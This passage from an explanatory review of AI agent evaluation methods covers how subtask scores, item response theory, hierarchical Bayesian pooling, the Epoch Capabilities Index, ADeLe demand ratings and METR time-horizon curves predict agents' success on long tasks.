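On the other hand, the success rates were much higher than they would be if goals failed independently. On the largest tasks, the best model, Grok 4.6, met 73.4% of the goals on average and succeeded in 52.4% of runs. If it had an independent 73.4% chance of meeting each goal, it would complete even a ten-goal task in less than 5% of runs. Since successful runs meet every goal, the failed runs must have met about 44% on average. As on The Last Ones, the overall average combines complete runs with runs that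 fell well short.

The relationship between the two scores also varied from model to model. GPT-5.6 Sol met 63.4% of the goals on the second-smallest group of tasks and succeeded in 23.3% of runs. Gemini 3.8 Flash met almost the same share on the middle group, 64.1%, but succeeded in 44.3% of runs. On the largest finance tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol met 85.8% of the goals but completed no tasks. An evaluator who used one model's results to convert goals met into a success rate would have made large errors with another model.

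Low partial scores didn't always mean that the work was too hard. Among failed runs where the agent submitted a final answer, 54.0% of those on the largest tasks had met fewer than a quarter of the goals and left more than half of the permitted tool calls unused, compared with 2.4% on the smallest tasks. These agents gave up early, even though the software prompted them to confirm that they wanted to stop. A better prompt might change this without making the model more capable, so a low score from a run that stopped early is weak evidence that the agent can't do the task.

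### Do the parts get worse in combination?

Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais (2026), in *Beyond the Leaderboard*, reviewed 27 papers on the failures of AI agents and concluded that being good at the component skills does not reliably lead to success on the whole task. In one of their examples, the 2024 benchmark TravelPlanner, GPT-4 produced an acceptable itinerary only 0.6% of the time, although it met individual requirements far more often. In another, a test of calling software tools, good results on single calls did not predict success over several turns.

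These examples alone don't show that agents combine the parts badly. An agent that met each of ten independent requirements 60% of the time would also meet all ten in only 0.6% of attempts. To show that agents combine the parts badly, a researcher has to compare an agent's success rate on the whole task with the rate expected from its success on the parts, and much of the evidence in the review doesn't include this comparison. The review also selected papers that analysed errors, and many of its results come from models that are now old.

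TravelPlanner also shows signs of a real problem. Its error analysis found that agents lost sight of the overall task while pursuing one goal, and forgot which requirements they had already met. Later reasoning models produced acceptable plans about 10% of the time, and the best combination of a model with separate checking software reached about 65%. Much of the original shortfall evidently came from failing to keep track of the requirements and check the plan against them.

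*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues, 2025) made the necessary comparison in a simulated world of toy blocks. In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible two-block tower without being told the blocks' heights. It could measure each block any number of times, but each measurement had a typical error of 10%. Averaging nine measurements would reduce that error to about 3%.

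The researchers first asked each model only to estimate the height of a block, and recorded its errors. They then simulated the tower task 10,000 times. In each simulation, they added recorded errors to the true heights, chose the two blocks that appeared tallest, and calculated the height of the tower those blocks would make. The average height was their prediction for a model that made full use of its ability to measure.

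The comparison, called goal-directedness, is (actual − random)/(predicted − random), where "random" is the average result of choosing blocks at random. If random towers average 15 cm, the prediction is 16.8 cm and the model's towers average 16.4 cm, its score is 1.4/1.8, or 0.78. A score of 1 means that the model did as well as its subtask results predicted. Other tasks involved dividing blocks into two towers of nearly equal height, building the towers despite random disturbances, and doing all of this with unknown block heights. For these tasks, the simulations also used the models' separately measured errors in listing, comparing, choosing and building arrangements.

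Most of the eight models, all from 2025 or earlier, did worse than predicted. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to the predictions. Models estimated heights reasonably well as a separate task, but often took too few measurements when this was only the first part of a larger job. Prompts that urged them to try harder helped only somewhat.

Everitt and colleagues interpret the gap as a failure to use abilities that the models had, distinct from the loss of performance that comes with longer text. Deciding how much effort each part deserves may also be an ability in itself, which the separate tests didn't measure. Under either interpretation, the subtask results overpredicted performance on the full tasks. The fruit-fly study suggests that later models have the same problem, since its agents wrote simpler programs when they had seven stages to complete. But the block tasks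 in Everitt and colleagues' study were very small, and excluding runs that went on too long may have made the models look better at the full tasks than they were.

### Which way the errors go

Some errors make subtask scores overstate an agent's ability to finish the whole task. The most direct are integration failures, where each piece works but the next stage can't use it. In SkillHorizon's social-media tasks, agents sometimes submitted exactly what a script had correctly calculated, but the next stage rejected it, usually because it broke a rule about sources or about the current load on an audience. A separate test of the script would have recorded a success each time. The rejection rate rose from 3.4% on the smallest tasks to 16.5% on the largest.

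Memory has a similar effect. When a long run fills the text window, the software replaces older messages with a summary. Liu and colleagues found that work depending on an earlier result passed its first check 84.5% of the time when that result was still in the agent's text, and 77.2% when it had been removed. Short subtask tests never fill the window, so they don't measure this drop. Tests of single agents also miss coordination failures between agents. Albayaydh and colleagues cite an analysis that attributed about 37% of failures in seven older multi-agent systems to misunderstandings or lost information between agents.

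Recovery from mistakes has the opposite effect. SkillHorizon gave agents more tool calls than the rule-based program had used. Among runs with a recorded failure within the program's number of calls, the extra calls raised the success rate from 13.6% to 70.8% on the smallest tasks and from 5.3% to 27.4% on the largest. Retries also closed most of the memory gap, to 91.8% against 89.8%. Alternative routes have the same effect as recovery, and they were one reason the milestone estimates in Højmark and colleagues' experiment were too low.

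Multiplying the pass rates of separate steps can therefore give an estimate that is too low or too high. Suppose an agent passes each of 32 steps 95% of the time when each is tested separately with one attempt. Multiplying these rates gives a 19% chance of finishing the task. If the agent can repair four out of five of its failures during a full run, each step effectively succeeds 99% of the time and the chance of finishing rises to 72%. If each of the 31 handovers between steps also has a 2% chance of failing, the chance of finishing drops to 39%. With a 6% chance of failure at each handover, it drops to 11%, though the separate tests would give the same results in all of these cases.

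A few full runs on shorter versions of a task would show which effect is stronger at that length, but the balance may change as the task grows. In SkillHorizon, agents given up to seven further checks eventually fixed 87.9% of failed goals on the smallest tasks and 73.0% on the largest. Handovers also became less reliable as tasks grew. An evaluator who measured the error on short tasks and applied the same correction to long ones would probably be too optimistic.

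## Inferring abilities from results on many tasks

Step counts and stage tests describe one task at a time. Evaluators usually have results for many agents on many tasks, and they can use these together to estimate each agent's ability and each task's difficulty. From these estimates, they can predict how an agent will do on a task that only other agents have tried.

### Why averages mislead

Suppose evaluators give two booking agents 100 requests each, but agent A's requests are mostly for direct flights and agent B's are mostly for trips with two connections.

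| Agent | Direct flights | Two connections | All requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 64 of 80 (80%) | 4 of 20 (20%) | 68% |
| B | 18 of 20 (90%) | 32 of 80 (40%) | 50% |

Agent B is better at both kinds of booking, but its average is 18 points lower because most of its requests were hard. The averages would be comparable if both agents had attempted the same requests. Over several years that rarely happens, because evaluators drop tests that have become too easy and add harder ones.

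*Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks* (Prunty, Tešić and colleagues, 2026) compares an average score to a high jumper's success rate. Knowing that an athlete has cleared 85% of attempts barely helps a coach predict the next jump unless the coach also knows how high the bar was.

### Item response theory

Psychologists developed item response theory to compare students who had taken different exams. In its simplest form, each agent has an ability θ and each task has a difficulty b on the same scale, and the chance of success depends only on the difference:

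P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

This is a logistic curve, which rises in an S shape from 0 to 1. An agent whose ability equals the task's difficulty succeeds half the time. It succeeds 73% of the time if its ability is one unit higher, and 88% of the time if it is two units higher. Each unit multiplies the odds of success by about 2.7.

The booking results fit abilities of 0 for agent A and 1 for agent B, and difficulties of −1.4 for direct flights and 1.4 for two connections. For agent B on two connections, the difference is 1 − 1.4 = −0.4, so the predicted success rate is 1/(1 + e^0.4), or 40%. The other three predictions are 92% for agent B on direct flights, and 80% and 20% for agent A, all within two points of the measured rates. In practice, software searches for the values that make the table of results most probable. If trips with one connection have an estimated difficulty of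 0, based on other agents' results, the formula predicts that agent A will book 50% of them and agent B 73%, although neither has tried one.

The formula depends only on the difference between ability and difficulty, so adding 5 to every ability and every difficulty would leave the predictions unchanged, and evaluators have to choose a zero point. Many versions also give each task a slope, which multiplies the difference θ − b. A task with a steep slope separates agents just above its difficulty from agents just below it. If the slope is shallow, the chance of success rises slowly over a wide range of abilities.

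A run is most informative when the agent has an even chance of success. Such a run carries about 25 times as much information about ability, by the usual statistical measure, as a run with a 1% chance. An evaluator can therefore estimate an agent's ability from tasks of medium difficulty, then calculate its chance on a task it never completed. For example, an agent with an ability of 0 has a 1 in 10,000 chance of completing a task with a difficulty of 9.2.

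That calculation depends on the task's difficulty and the shape of the curve far from the middle, and the evaluator may not know either. The difficulty is hard to estimate until some agent completes the task. As for the shape, the same agent's success rate would be about six times higher with a slope of 0.8 instead of 1, but tests near the 50% mark would barely distinguish the two slopes.

The standard method also treats each result as independent once ability and difficulty are known. This assumption fails within a single run, since a run that goes well on one part tends to go well on the others. *FrontierCS 2* (2026), a benchmark of computer-science research tasks, handles this by estimating a separate effect for each run, which raises or lowers all of that run's results together. It uses both which metrics the agent beat a human reference solution on and how far the agent's final score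 was above or below the reference, so even a failed run helps to estimate ability. The resulting ranking, with Claude Opus 5.5 first, was almost the same as a ranking by simple pass rate. Item response theory changes a ranking most when agents have taken different tests.

### Borrowing strength when data are few

Estimating an ability or a difficulty requires a reasonable number of results, but agent tests often provide few because they are expensive to run. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute therefore use hierarchical Bayesian models, which use the results from each task to inform estimates for related tasks.

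Suppose a booking agent succeeds in 40% of runs across a group of similar requests, then fails both of its runs on a new one. Using only the two new runs gives an estimate of 0% for the new request, and pooling all the runs gives about 40%. A hierarchical model gives an estimate in between. If the group average carries as much weight as ten runs, the estimate is (4 + 0)/(10 + 2), or 33%. If the agent had instead failed 100 out of 100 runs on the new request, the estimate would be 4/110, or under 4%. The model estimates the weight from the data, and gives the average more weight when the agent's success rates are more similar across the group.

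Statisticians call this partial pooling, and they call the movement towards the average shrinkage. Partial pooling keeps an evaluator from reading too much into two failures, but it can hide a real exception. If the new request requires a skill that the others do not, 33% is far too high. To decide which tasks to pool, the evaluator therefore has to judge what they have in common.

*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) describes the institute's version, which can include several levels at once, with runs grouped within tasks, tasks within subject areas, and subject areas within AI models. The institute also publishes it as a software package that reads logs from the institute's evaluation software, Inspect.

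In one example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions, with estimated success rates of 47% and 84%. A simple average over all the questions would be about 78%, close to the reasoning rate because there were about five times as many reasoning questions. The hierarchical estimate of overall performance was halfway between the two areas because of a choice to weight them equally, and its interval was wide enough to include both. The wide interval is appropriate, since results in two areas are weak evidence about a third.

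A second example used GAIA, the set of assistant tasks that supplied most of the tasks in the milestone experiment. Four AI models, all now old, attempted 165 tasks with about ten runs per task. On most tasks, a model either passed every time or failed every time, so further repeats would have added little. A statistical model that gave each task its own success probability fitted these results much better than one that did not. More reasoning effort helped o3-mini at every difficulty level and helped o1 on all but the hardest tasks.

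Critics of Bayesian methods object that choosing a starting distribution, or prior, is subjective. Luettgau and colleagues reply that a prior is at least stated openly, so others can challenge it, and that treating every success rate as equally likely is also an assumption. They recommend using weak priors, which data can easily outweigh, and checking beforehand that the priors imply sensible results. But with two runs per task, even a weak prior can affect the answer, so an evaluator should repeat the analysis with a different prior.

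One of their rules for comparing AI models makes it too easy to judge two models equal. They conclude that two models perform equally well if the narrower of their intervals lies entirely inside the wider one. But a model with five successes in ten runs has an interval of roughly 23% to 77%, which contains the interval of almost any middling model that has had 1,000 runs, so they may judge two models equal only because one has had very few tests.

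When data were plentiful, the hierarchical analysis found much the same differences between AI models as ordinary statistical tests. Its benefit should be larger when data are scarce or when similar questions make the results less independent than they look. *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* (Llewellyn and Gray) grouped similar prompts in tests of resistance to attack and used a hierarchical model to correct for the overlap. This reduced the average error of its performance measures by 4% to 73%.

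### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, applies the logistic formula to whole benchmarks instead of single questions. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) uses 1,324 scores from 179 AI models on 38 benchmarks, which cover less than a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. Two benchmarks can still be compared when no model has taken both, as long as other results link them. For example, if one model has taken an old test and an intermediate one, and another has taken the intermediate test and a new one, the intermediate test connects the old test's difficulty to the new one's.

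The published version, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), now combines 41 benchmarks. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and gives every other model a 90% interval relative to those two. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares WeirdML and ARC-AGI, which have the same difficulty (145.4) but different slopes (0.08 and 0.21). A model with an ECI of 150 should score 59% on WeirdML and 72% on ARC-AGI. Raising a score from 20% to 80% takes about 35 ECI points on WeirdML and about 13 on ARC-AGI.

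The index lets researchers compare AI models released years apart, but it loses much of the meaning of the original scores. Unlike a score of 90% on a mathematics test, which refers to particular questions, an ECI of 150 doesn't refer to any task until someone converts it back into expected benchmark scores. Ho and colleagues also found that their scale explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon.

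A single number also doesn't show what each AI model is good at. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the formula explained 81% of the variation on average. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images, and Gemini models did better. Someone choosing a model for coding would learn more from the coding scores, and Epoch AI publishes separate indices for software engineering and mathematics.

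Because the index uses benchmark averages, it also depends on how people have grouped the questions into benchmarks. Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its influence, even though the questions and answers would be the same. The estimated difficulty of the newest benchmarks is probably too high as well, because few AI models do well enough on them to show where the curve rises.

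Distances on the scale are harder to defend than rankings. *General capability*, an essay on measuring AI progress, argues that if benchmark data show only which AI model is better, and not by how much, they cannot show whether progress is speeding up. Within the formula, an ECI point is a fixed change in the odds of success on a given benchmark. But an analyst could stretch the top of the scale, change the curves to match, and get exactly the same predictions. Ho and colleagues estimated that progress at the frontier was nearly twice as fast from April 2024 onward. However, their method also detected acceleration an average of 38% of the time in simulated data that had none, and they recommend using it only to flag cases for further study.

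Conclusions about direction are more robust. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic AI evaluations, replaced ECI with two other general indices, and two of its main findings kept the same direction with either one.

### Looking for several abilities in the scores

Some tests are easy for people and hard for AI models, so a single difficulty value per test cannot fit both. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index with human* extends the index to four abilities for this reason. Researchers have often used factor analysis to estimate how many abilities there are. This method looks for a few hidden variables that could explain why scores on different tests rise and fall together. If AI models that are good at physics questions are also good at chemistry questions, one factor can account for both. Researchers then name each factor, for example "reasoning", based on the tests that depend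 on it most.

Several recent studies found that a single factor explains most of the differences:

- *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed 156 AI models on ten benchmarks and found one factor that explained 75% of the variance.
- *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) found one that explained almost 70%, although a comparison with random data supported up to three.
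- *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) used a related method, principal component analysis, and found a component that explained 90%. This came from only 19 AI models and five benchmarks. The five did not include MMLU-Pro, a knowledge test whose scores had almost no correlation with those on HumanEval, a coding test.

AI models' scores on different tasks could rise together for reasons other than a single general ability. Among children aged 4 to 14, for example, height and vocabulary increase together because older children are taller and know more words, so one factor would explain much of both. AI models differ in size, and *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) suggests that the first component in such analyses may largely reflect those differences. Another explanation, from the study of 156 models, is that many popular benchmarks measure the same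 thing. *AI Cartography* (2026) writes out rival structures as equations precise enough to test, including one where every benchmark measures a separate, unrelated ability and one where a single ability explains everything that the benchmarks share.

The number of factors has also varied between studies. The ADeLe Team, which developed a competing method, notes that earlier analyses found one, two or three, and blames changing populations of AI models and narrow sets of benchmarks. Factor analysis can only detect abilities in which the tested models differ. If every model can read English, reading English will not appear as a factor, even though every question requires it. An ability that no model has will not appear either. Human populations change slowly enough for psychologists to get fairly stable factors, but AI models from two years ago have very different strengths from current ones.

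### ADeLe

ADeLe, short for "annotated demand levels", starts from a list of abilities instead of inferring them from the scores. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature* in 2026) introduced the method. ADeLe has 18 scales for what a question demands. Eleven cover general abilities such as logical reasoning, attention and understanding other people's minds, and five cover areas of knowledge. The other two measure how unusual the question is and how much work it involves, based on the time a competent person would need. A nineteenth number records how hard the answer is to guess.

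Each scale runs from 0, for no demand, to 5 or more. As a rule of thumb, about one person in 10 can answer a question at level 2, one in 100 at level 3, and one in 1,000 at level 4. The same question can have different levels on different scales. A puzzle that asks where a girl will look for a marble that somebody moved while she was away may be level 4 for understanding minds and level 0 for quantitative reasoning.

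The researchers had GPT-4o rate 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks on all 18 scales, producing about 290,000 ratings. They then gave the questions to 15 AI models from OpenAI, Meta and DeepSeek. A model's ability on a scale is the demand level at which it succeeds half the time. Since a question can be hard for several reasons, they estimated each ability from questions where no other demand was higher than the one they were measuring.

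For example, Llama 3.1 405B had an ability of 4.3 in natural-science knowledge, based on 3,785 questions, of which it answered 62% correctly. If the test contained many more copies of the hardest questions, that percentage would fall below 40%, but the success rate at each level, and therefore the ability, would stay the same. The estimate uses only Llama's own results, so adding other AI models would not change it. An ECI score, by contrast, can change when Epoch AI adds new models or benchmarks.

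The 18 abilities form a profile that an evaluator can compare with the demands of a new question to predict a failure and explain it. Suppose a booking agent has an ability of 4 in reading and 2 in arithmetic. It will probably fail a request that demands level 1 reading and level 4 arithmetic, because its strength in reading does not make up for its weakness in arithmetic.

For their main predictions, Zhou and colleagues trained a separate predictor for each AI model instead of comparing profiles directly. Each predictor is a random forest, a standard method that combines many decision trees. It learns from the 19 numbers for each question and whether the model answered correctly, then estimates the model's chance of answering a new question correctly. The researchers compared this method with two predictors that work from the question's text. One was a random forest that used word embeddings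 (lists of numbers that represent the meanings of words), and the other was a small Llama model trained to predict success.

The table gives two measures for each predictor, averaged over the 15 AI models with more weight on the more accurate ones. The first is the chance that a question the model gets right receives a higher predicted probability than one it gets wrong, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The second, in brackets, is the average gap in percentage points between predicted probabilities and actual success rates.

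| What the predictor had not seen | Demand ratings | Word embeddings | Trained Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.84 (1.1) | 0.81 (3.2) | 0.84 (4.3) |
| Whole new tasks | 0.81 (2.2) | 0.74 (4.7) | 0.79 (7.5) |
| Whole new benchmarks | 0.75 (3.7) | 0.48 (11.4) | 0.69 (12.1) |

On familiar tasks, predictions from the demand ratings separated successes from failures only as well as the trained Llama model's did, although their probabilities were more accurate. Their advantage grew on unfamiliar tasks, where evaluators most need predictions. Once the questions had ratings, training a predictor took four seconds on a laptop processor, compared with 300 hours on a graphics processor for Llama. An AI model's average score, the usual basis for a forecast, gives every question the same probability, so it cannot separate successes from failures.

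Still, 0.75 means the predictor puts one pair in four in the wrong order, and it did worse for the stronger reasoning models. On new benchmarks, the figure fell from 0.88 to 0.83 for GPT-4o and from 0.85 to 0.71 for OpenAI's o1. The researchers attribute much of this to a lack of very hard questions, a problem that is more serious now because current models are far stronger than o1. The researchers had also removed over a quarter of the original questions, including many that seemed ambiguous or hard to grade, so results on real requests may be harder to predict.

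### Who rates the demands

GPT-4o rated the questions and was also one of the AI models tested. If it rates a question as demanding because it has trouble answering it, the ratings could predict failure without measuring the abilities on the scales.

Prunty and colleagues, who use the same approach for workplace tasks, reply that the two roles are separate because the rating model applies a rubric that human experts wrote. Zhou and colleagues also checked GPT-4o's ratings. Five of the researchers rated a sample of 900, with three people rating each one, and settled their larger disagreements by discussion. On an index where 0.7 counts as good agreement, GPT-4o averaged 0.86 against their consensus, while the humans had averaged 0.83 with one another before the discussion.

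This shows that GPT-4o applies the rubrics about as consistently as people do. But because the index compares disagreement with what random ratings would produce, a score of 0.86 on a six-level scale is still compatible with a typical difference of about one level. By the rule of thumb, one level is a tenfold difference in how many people could answer. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) found that small errors in language models' ratings can greatly affect later analysis. Even with the best 70-billion-parameter models it tested, the risk of a wrong statistical conclusion was 31%, and this risk varied widely between kinds of rating.

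The results on new benchmarks are stronger evidence for the ratings, because ratings that were mostly noise could not have predicted them. They do not rule out circularity, though, since the same questions tend to be hard for different AI models. GPT-4o, which produced the ratings, was the most predictable of the 15 models on familiar tasks. It was also the most predictable from word embeddings, which do not involve its ratings, so circularity may not explain the result. Repeating the ratings with an unrelated AI model, and with humans on a larger sample, would be a more direct check.

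The levels must also mean the same thing on different scales for a profile to show that an AI model is better at one ability than another. The researchers used the one-in-ten rule as a guide for writing the rubrics, but did not measure how many people could answer each question. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) tries to correct the levels using human test results. The people who took those tests were not typical of the world's population, so the paper uses a language model to help adjust for the difference, which means the levels still depend partly on AI judgement.

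### Whether the dimensions are real abilities

Even if every rating is correct, AI models may not have 18 separate abilities. Zhou and colleagues found that six of the scales predicted success nearly as well as all 19 numbers. Prunty and colleagues chose a different set of 18, with more emphasis on memory, self-control and handling objects. The ADeLe Team says that the initial choice of scales matters little as long as researchers test how well the scales predict results.

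The team defends the scales as conceptually distinct because a question can make a high demand on one and a low demand on another. Most correlations between demands were low or moderate, and only two were above 0.8. This is good evidence that the scales describe different features of questions, but it does not show that an AI model handles those features with separate mechanisms, or that training could improve one ability and leave the others unchanged.

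The 18 scales and the single factor therefore conflict less than they seem to, because factor analysis describes how AI models differ from one another, while demand ratings describe how questions differ. If better models were better at everything by the same amount, one factor would explain the differences between them, but each model could still fail arithmetic questions far more often than reading questions. An evaluator may need only the one factor to rank models, but also needs to know what a task demands to predict whether a particular model will complete it.

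The demand ratings would have to change for long agent tasks. The ADeLe questions are text problems with a single answer that software can check, and few of them test interaction or adapting a plan. A booking agent may need only level 2 reasoning at each step and still fail because it has 50 steps to complete. The scale for the amount of work covers some of this, but its top level is "5 or more", as on the other scales. Nobody has shown that a predictor trained on short questions works for tasks that take a person days.

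## Success rates and the length of tasks

METR rates a task's difficulty by how long it takes a person, and expresses an agent's ability as a time horizon, usually the length of task the agent completes half the time. If success rates fall regularly as tasks get longer, evaluators can use an agent's results on short tasks to estimate its chance of completing longer ones. Researchers disagree about how regular the decline is and what causes it.

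### How METR measures a time horizon

METR pays software engineers and other specialists to attempt each task, then takes the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts. For example, successes in one hour and four hours give a human time of two hours. These people have about five years of experience on average but have never seen the project. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* therefore compares an eight-hour task to what a new hire could do in eight hours. Someone who knows the code may need much less time. The agent attempts each task six times. It is usually several times faster than the humans, but its speed does not affect the result.

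METR then fits a curve to each agent's successes and failures. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, give the formula as:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log2(t)

Here p is the probability of success, t is the human time in minutes, and α and β are numbers that the software fits to the agent's results. At a success rate of 50%, the left side is zero, so the 50% horizon is 2^(α/β) minutes. Each doubling of the human time subtracts β from the left side. For an agent with a 50% horizon of two hours and a β of 0.6, the predicted success rate is 77% on half-hour tasks and 23% on eight-hour tasks. The agent's 80% horizon is 24 minutes.

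In January 2026, METR began using Time Horizon 1.1, a suite of 228 software tasks, the longest of which take a person about 30 hours. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no valid human timing and used an expert's estimate.

METR published its first results in March 2025. The best model then was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, and horizons had been doubling about every seven months. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published the latest results on 20 November 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the doubling time is about 3.6 months.

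The November update added much longer tasks and some that call for judgement, where models did worse. One such task was to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the models' designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). A horizon of a working week therefore applies to well-specified tasks with checkable answers, not to everything a person does in a week.

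### A constant rate of failure

METR chose its curve because it fitted the data, without a theory of why agents fail. Ord proposed one in 2025. It assumes that a task is a chain of subtasks that must all succeed, and that the agent has the same chance q of getting through each minute of human work without a fatal mistake. The agent's chance of finishing a t-minute task is then q^t, so doubling the task's length squares the chance. An agent that completes 70% of one-hour tasks would therefore complete 49% of two-hour tasks and 24% of four-hour tasks.

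Radioactive atoms decay in the same way, so each agent has a half-life, h, which is also its 50% horizon. Its success rate can be written as:

P(success) = (1/2)^(t/h)

The model explains why an agent with a time horizon of one day can't be expected to complete two days' work. If the agent has a 50% chance of completing Monday's work and a 50% chance of completing Tuesday's, it has only a 25% chance of completing both.

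Solving the formula for t gives a horizon of h × ln(p)/ln(1/2) at any other success rate p. The table compares these horizons with those from METR's curve when β is 0.6, for an agent with a 50% horizon of eight hours.

| Required success rate | Fraction of the 50% horizon, constant rate | Task length, constant rate | Task length, METR's curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1/3.1 | 2 hours 35 minutes | 1 hour 37 minutes |
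| 90% | 1/6.6 | 73 minutes | 38 minutes |
| 99% | 1/69 | 7 minutes | 2.4 minutes |
| 99.9% | 1/693 | 42 seconds | 10 seconds |

Ord rounds the 80%, 90%, 99% and 99.9% horizons to 1/3, 1/7, 1/70 and 1/700 of the 50% horizon. Each additional nine of reliability, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, divides the horizon by about ten. If horizons double every 3.6 months, the 99% horizon reaches a given length about 22 months after the 50% horizon does, and the 99.9% horizon reaches it nearly three years after.

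The two curves agree at 50% but differ by a factor of four at 99.9%, so a forecast of very reliable performance depends heavily on which curve is right. Direct measurement would settle this, but METR does not report a 99% horizon because that would take many more tasks, most of them very short. The tasks would also have to be almost flawless, since even a perfect agent will score 98% if 2% of them are broken.

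Ord drew exponential curves over METR's 2025 data and judged that they fitted about as well as METR's own curves, using one adjustable parameter per agent instead of two. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a constant failure rate predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes. METR measured 15 minutes, and the difference is within the margin of error. Ord did not run a formal statistical comparison and presented the result as suggestive.

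### Recovery and mixed difficulty

Human results did not fit a constant rate. The people in METR's 2025 study succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, and still succeeded more than 20% of the time at 12 hours. Twelve hours is eight half-lives, so a constant rate predicts 0.4%. (Ord's paper gives 6.25%, because it halves the rate at the last two doublings where the model requires squaring it.)

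Ord suggested that people may be better than agents at correcting earlier mistakes. If a mistake only delays the work, a longer task brings more chances to fix mistakes as well as make them, so the success rate falls more slowly. Agents can recover from mistakes too, as the extra tool calls in SkillHorizon showed.

Another explanation is that the tasks differ in difficulty. Suppose half of all tasks are routine, with a half-life of 16 hours for a particular agent, and half are difficult, with a half-life of one hour. The agent completes 84% of routine four-hour tasks and 6% of difficult ones, or about 45% overall. A single constant failure rate fitted to that 45% predicts 4% success on 16-hour tasks, but the agent will complete 25% of them, almost all routine. The failure rate per hour seems to fall as tasks get longer, although it is constant within every task.

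In METR's data, tasks of similar length differ a lot in difficulty. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded in every run on about a third, failed in every run on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it has an even chance on each task in the mixed third, a second attempt raises the share of tasks completed at least once from 50% to about 58%. Treating the 50% success rate as an even chance on every task would give 75%, which overestimates the value of a second attempt.

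Mixed difficulty also makes an 80% horizon ambiguous. It could be the length at which the average success rate over all tasks is 80%, or the length at which a task of typical difficulty has an 80% chance of success. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) summarises an analysis by Moss in which the choice of definition changes the 80% horizon by about a factor of ten.

### Later tests of the constant rate

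A constant failure rate fitted newer models less well. In late 2025, METR gave Claude Opus 4.5 a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. The 80% horizon was less than a tenth as long as the 50% horizon, while a constant failure rate predicts about a third.

Later analyses therefore used a Weibull curve, which has an extra number, called the shape, that lets the failure rate change during a task. The rate is constant if the shape is 1, falls if it is lower, and rises if it is higher. According to Zhao, Hamilton (2026) found shapes of 0.6 to 0.9 for leading models and about 0.37 for humans. Ord then abandoned the constant rate in February 2026 and concluded that agents' failure rates decline as a task goes on.

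Zhao argues that this conclusion does not follow, for the reason shown in the example of routine and difficult tasks. A fitted shape below 1 could come from failure rates that fall within each task, or from constant or even rising rates on tasks of mixed difficulty. On METR's type of curve, all three are possible whenever the 80% horizon is less than a quarter of the 50% horizon, and more data of the same kind would not show which is correct.

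However, repeated runs of the same task can help separate the explanations. In the example, the agent's chance of completing a two-hour task in both of two runs is 84% for routine tasks and 6% for difficult ones, or 45% on average, which is exactly its success rate on four-hour tasks. When the failure rate within each task is constant, two two-hour runs carry the same risk as one four-hour run, whatever the mix of tasks. If the failure rate rises during a task, the four-hour run is riskier because it includes the later hours, when failure is more likely. The chance of two successes at two hours then matches the success rate on tasks somewhat shorter than four hours. If the failure rate falls during a task, that chance matches the success rate on tasks longer than four hours.

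Zhao applied this test to METR's published runs. A constant failure rate gives a multiplier of 2, but the median for the strongest models was about 1.3 in METR's older data and 1.4 in the newer data. None of the main analyses gave a 95% interval entirely on the side of falling failure rates. In a separate study that Zhao cites, Merlet Echavarría compared single runs with sets of four. Requiring all four runs to succeed shortened the 50% horizon by a factor of about 2.3 or 2.4, while a constant failure rate would shorten it by a factor of 4.

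These results are hard to reconcile with a falling failure rate, but they are weaker evidence for a rising one. Runs that METR launched together may share a fault, such as a slow server, which would make their results agree more often and lower the multiplier, so Zhao also compared runs launched at different times. The intervals still indicated a rising rate for all five of the strongest models in the older data, but for only three of five in the newer data. When Zhao used all pairs of runs in the newer data but only the tasks that people had actually been timed on, none of the ten strongest models clearly departed from a constant rate.

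A low multiplier can also arise simply because an agent has the skills for some tasks and lacks them for others, with longer tasks more likely to require a skill it lacks. If it always solved the tasks it had the skills for and never solved the rest, the multiplier would be 1, even if nothing changed as a task went on. METR's tasks each come in only one length, so Zhao's test can't distinguish this explanation from accumulating mistakes. Sinha and colleagues found that models make more mistakes after a record of earlier errors, which supports accumulation, though models that reason at length were largely unaffected.

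Separating these explanations requires experiments that vary the length of a single task. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) does this for nine models, using tasks such as applying a long series of edits to a text. It compares a constant proportional loss per step, a straight-line decline, and a threshold beyond which performance collapses. The constant proportional loss fitted best in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. In the others, strong models stayed nearly perfect up to a critical length and then failed. Success fell fastest in the task where one wrong edit spoils everything after it, which is the situation Ord's model describes.

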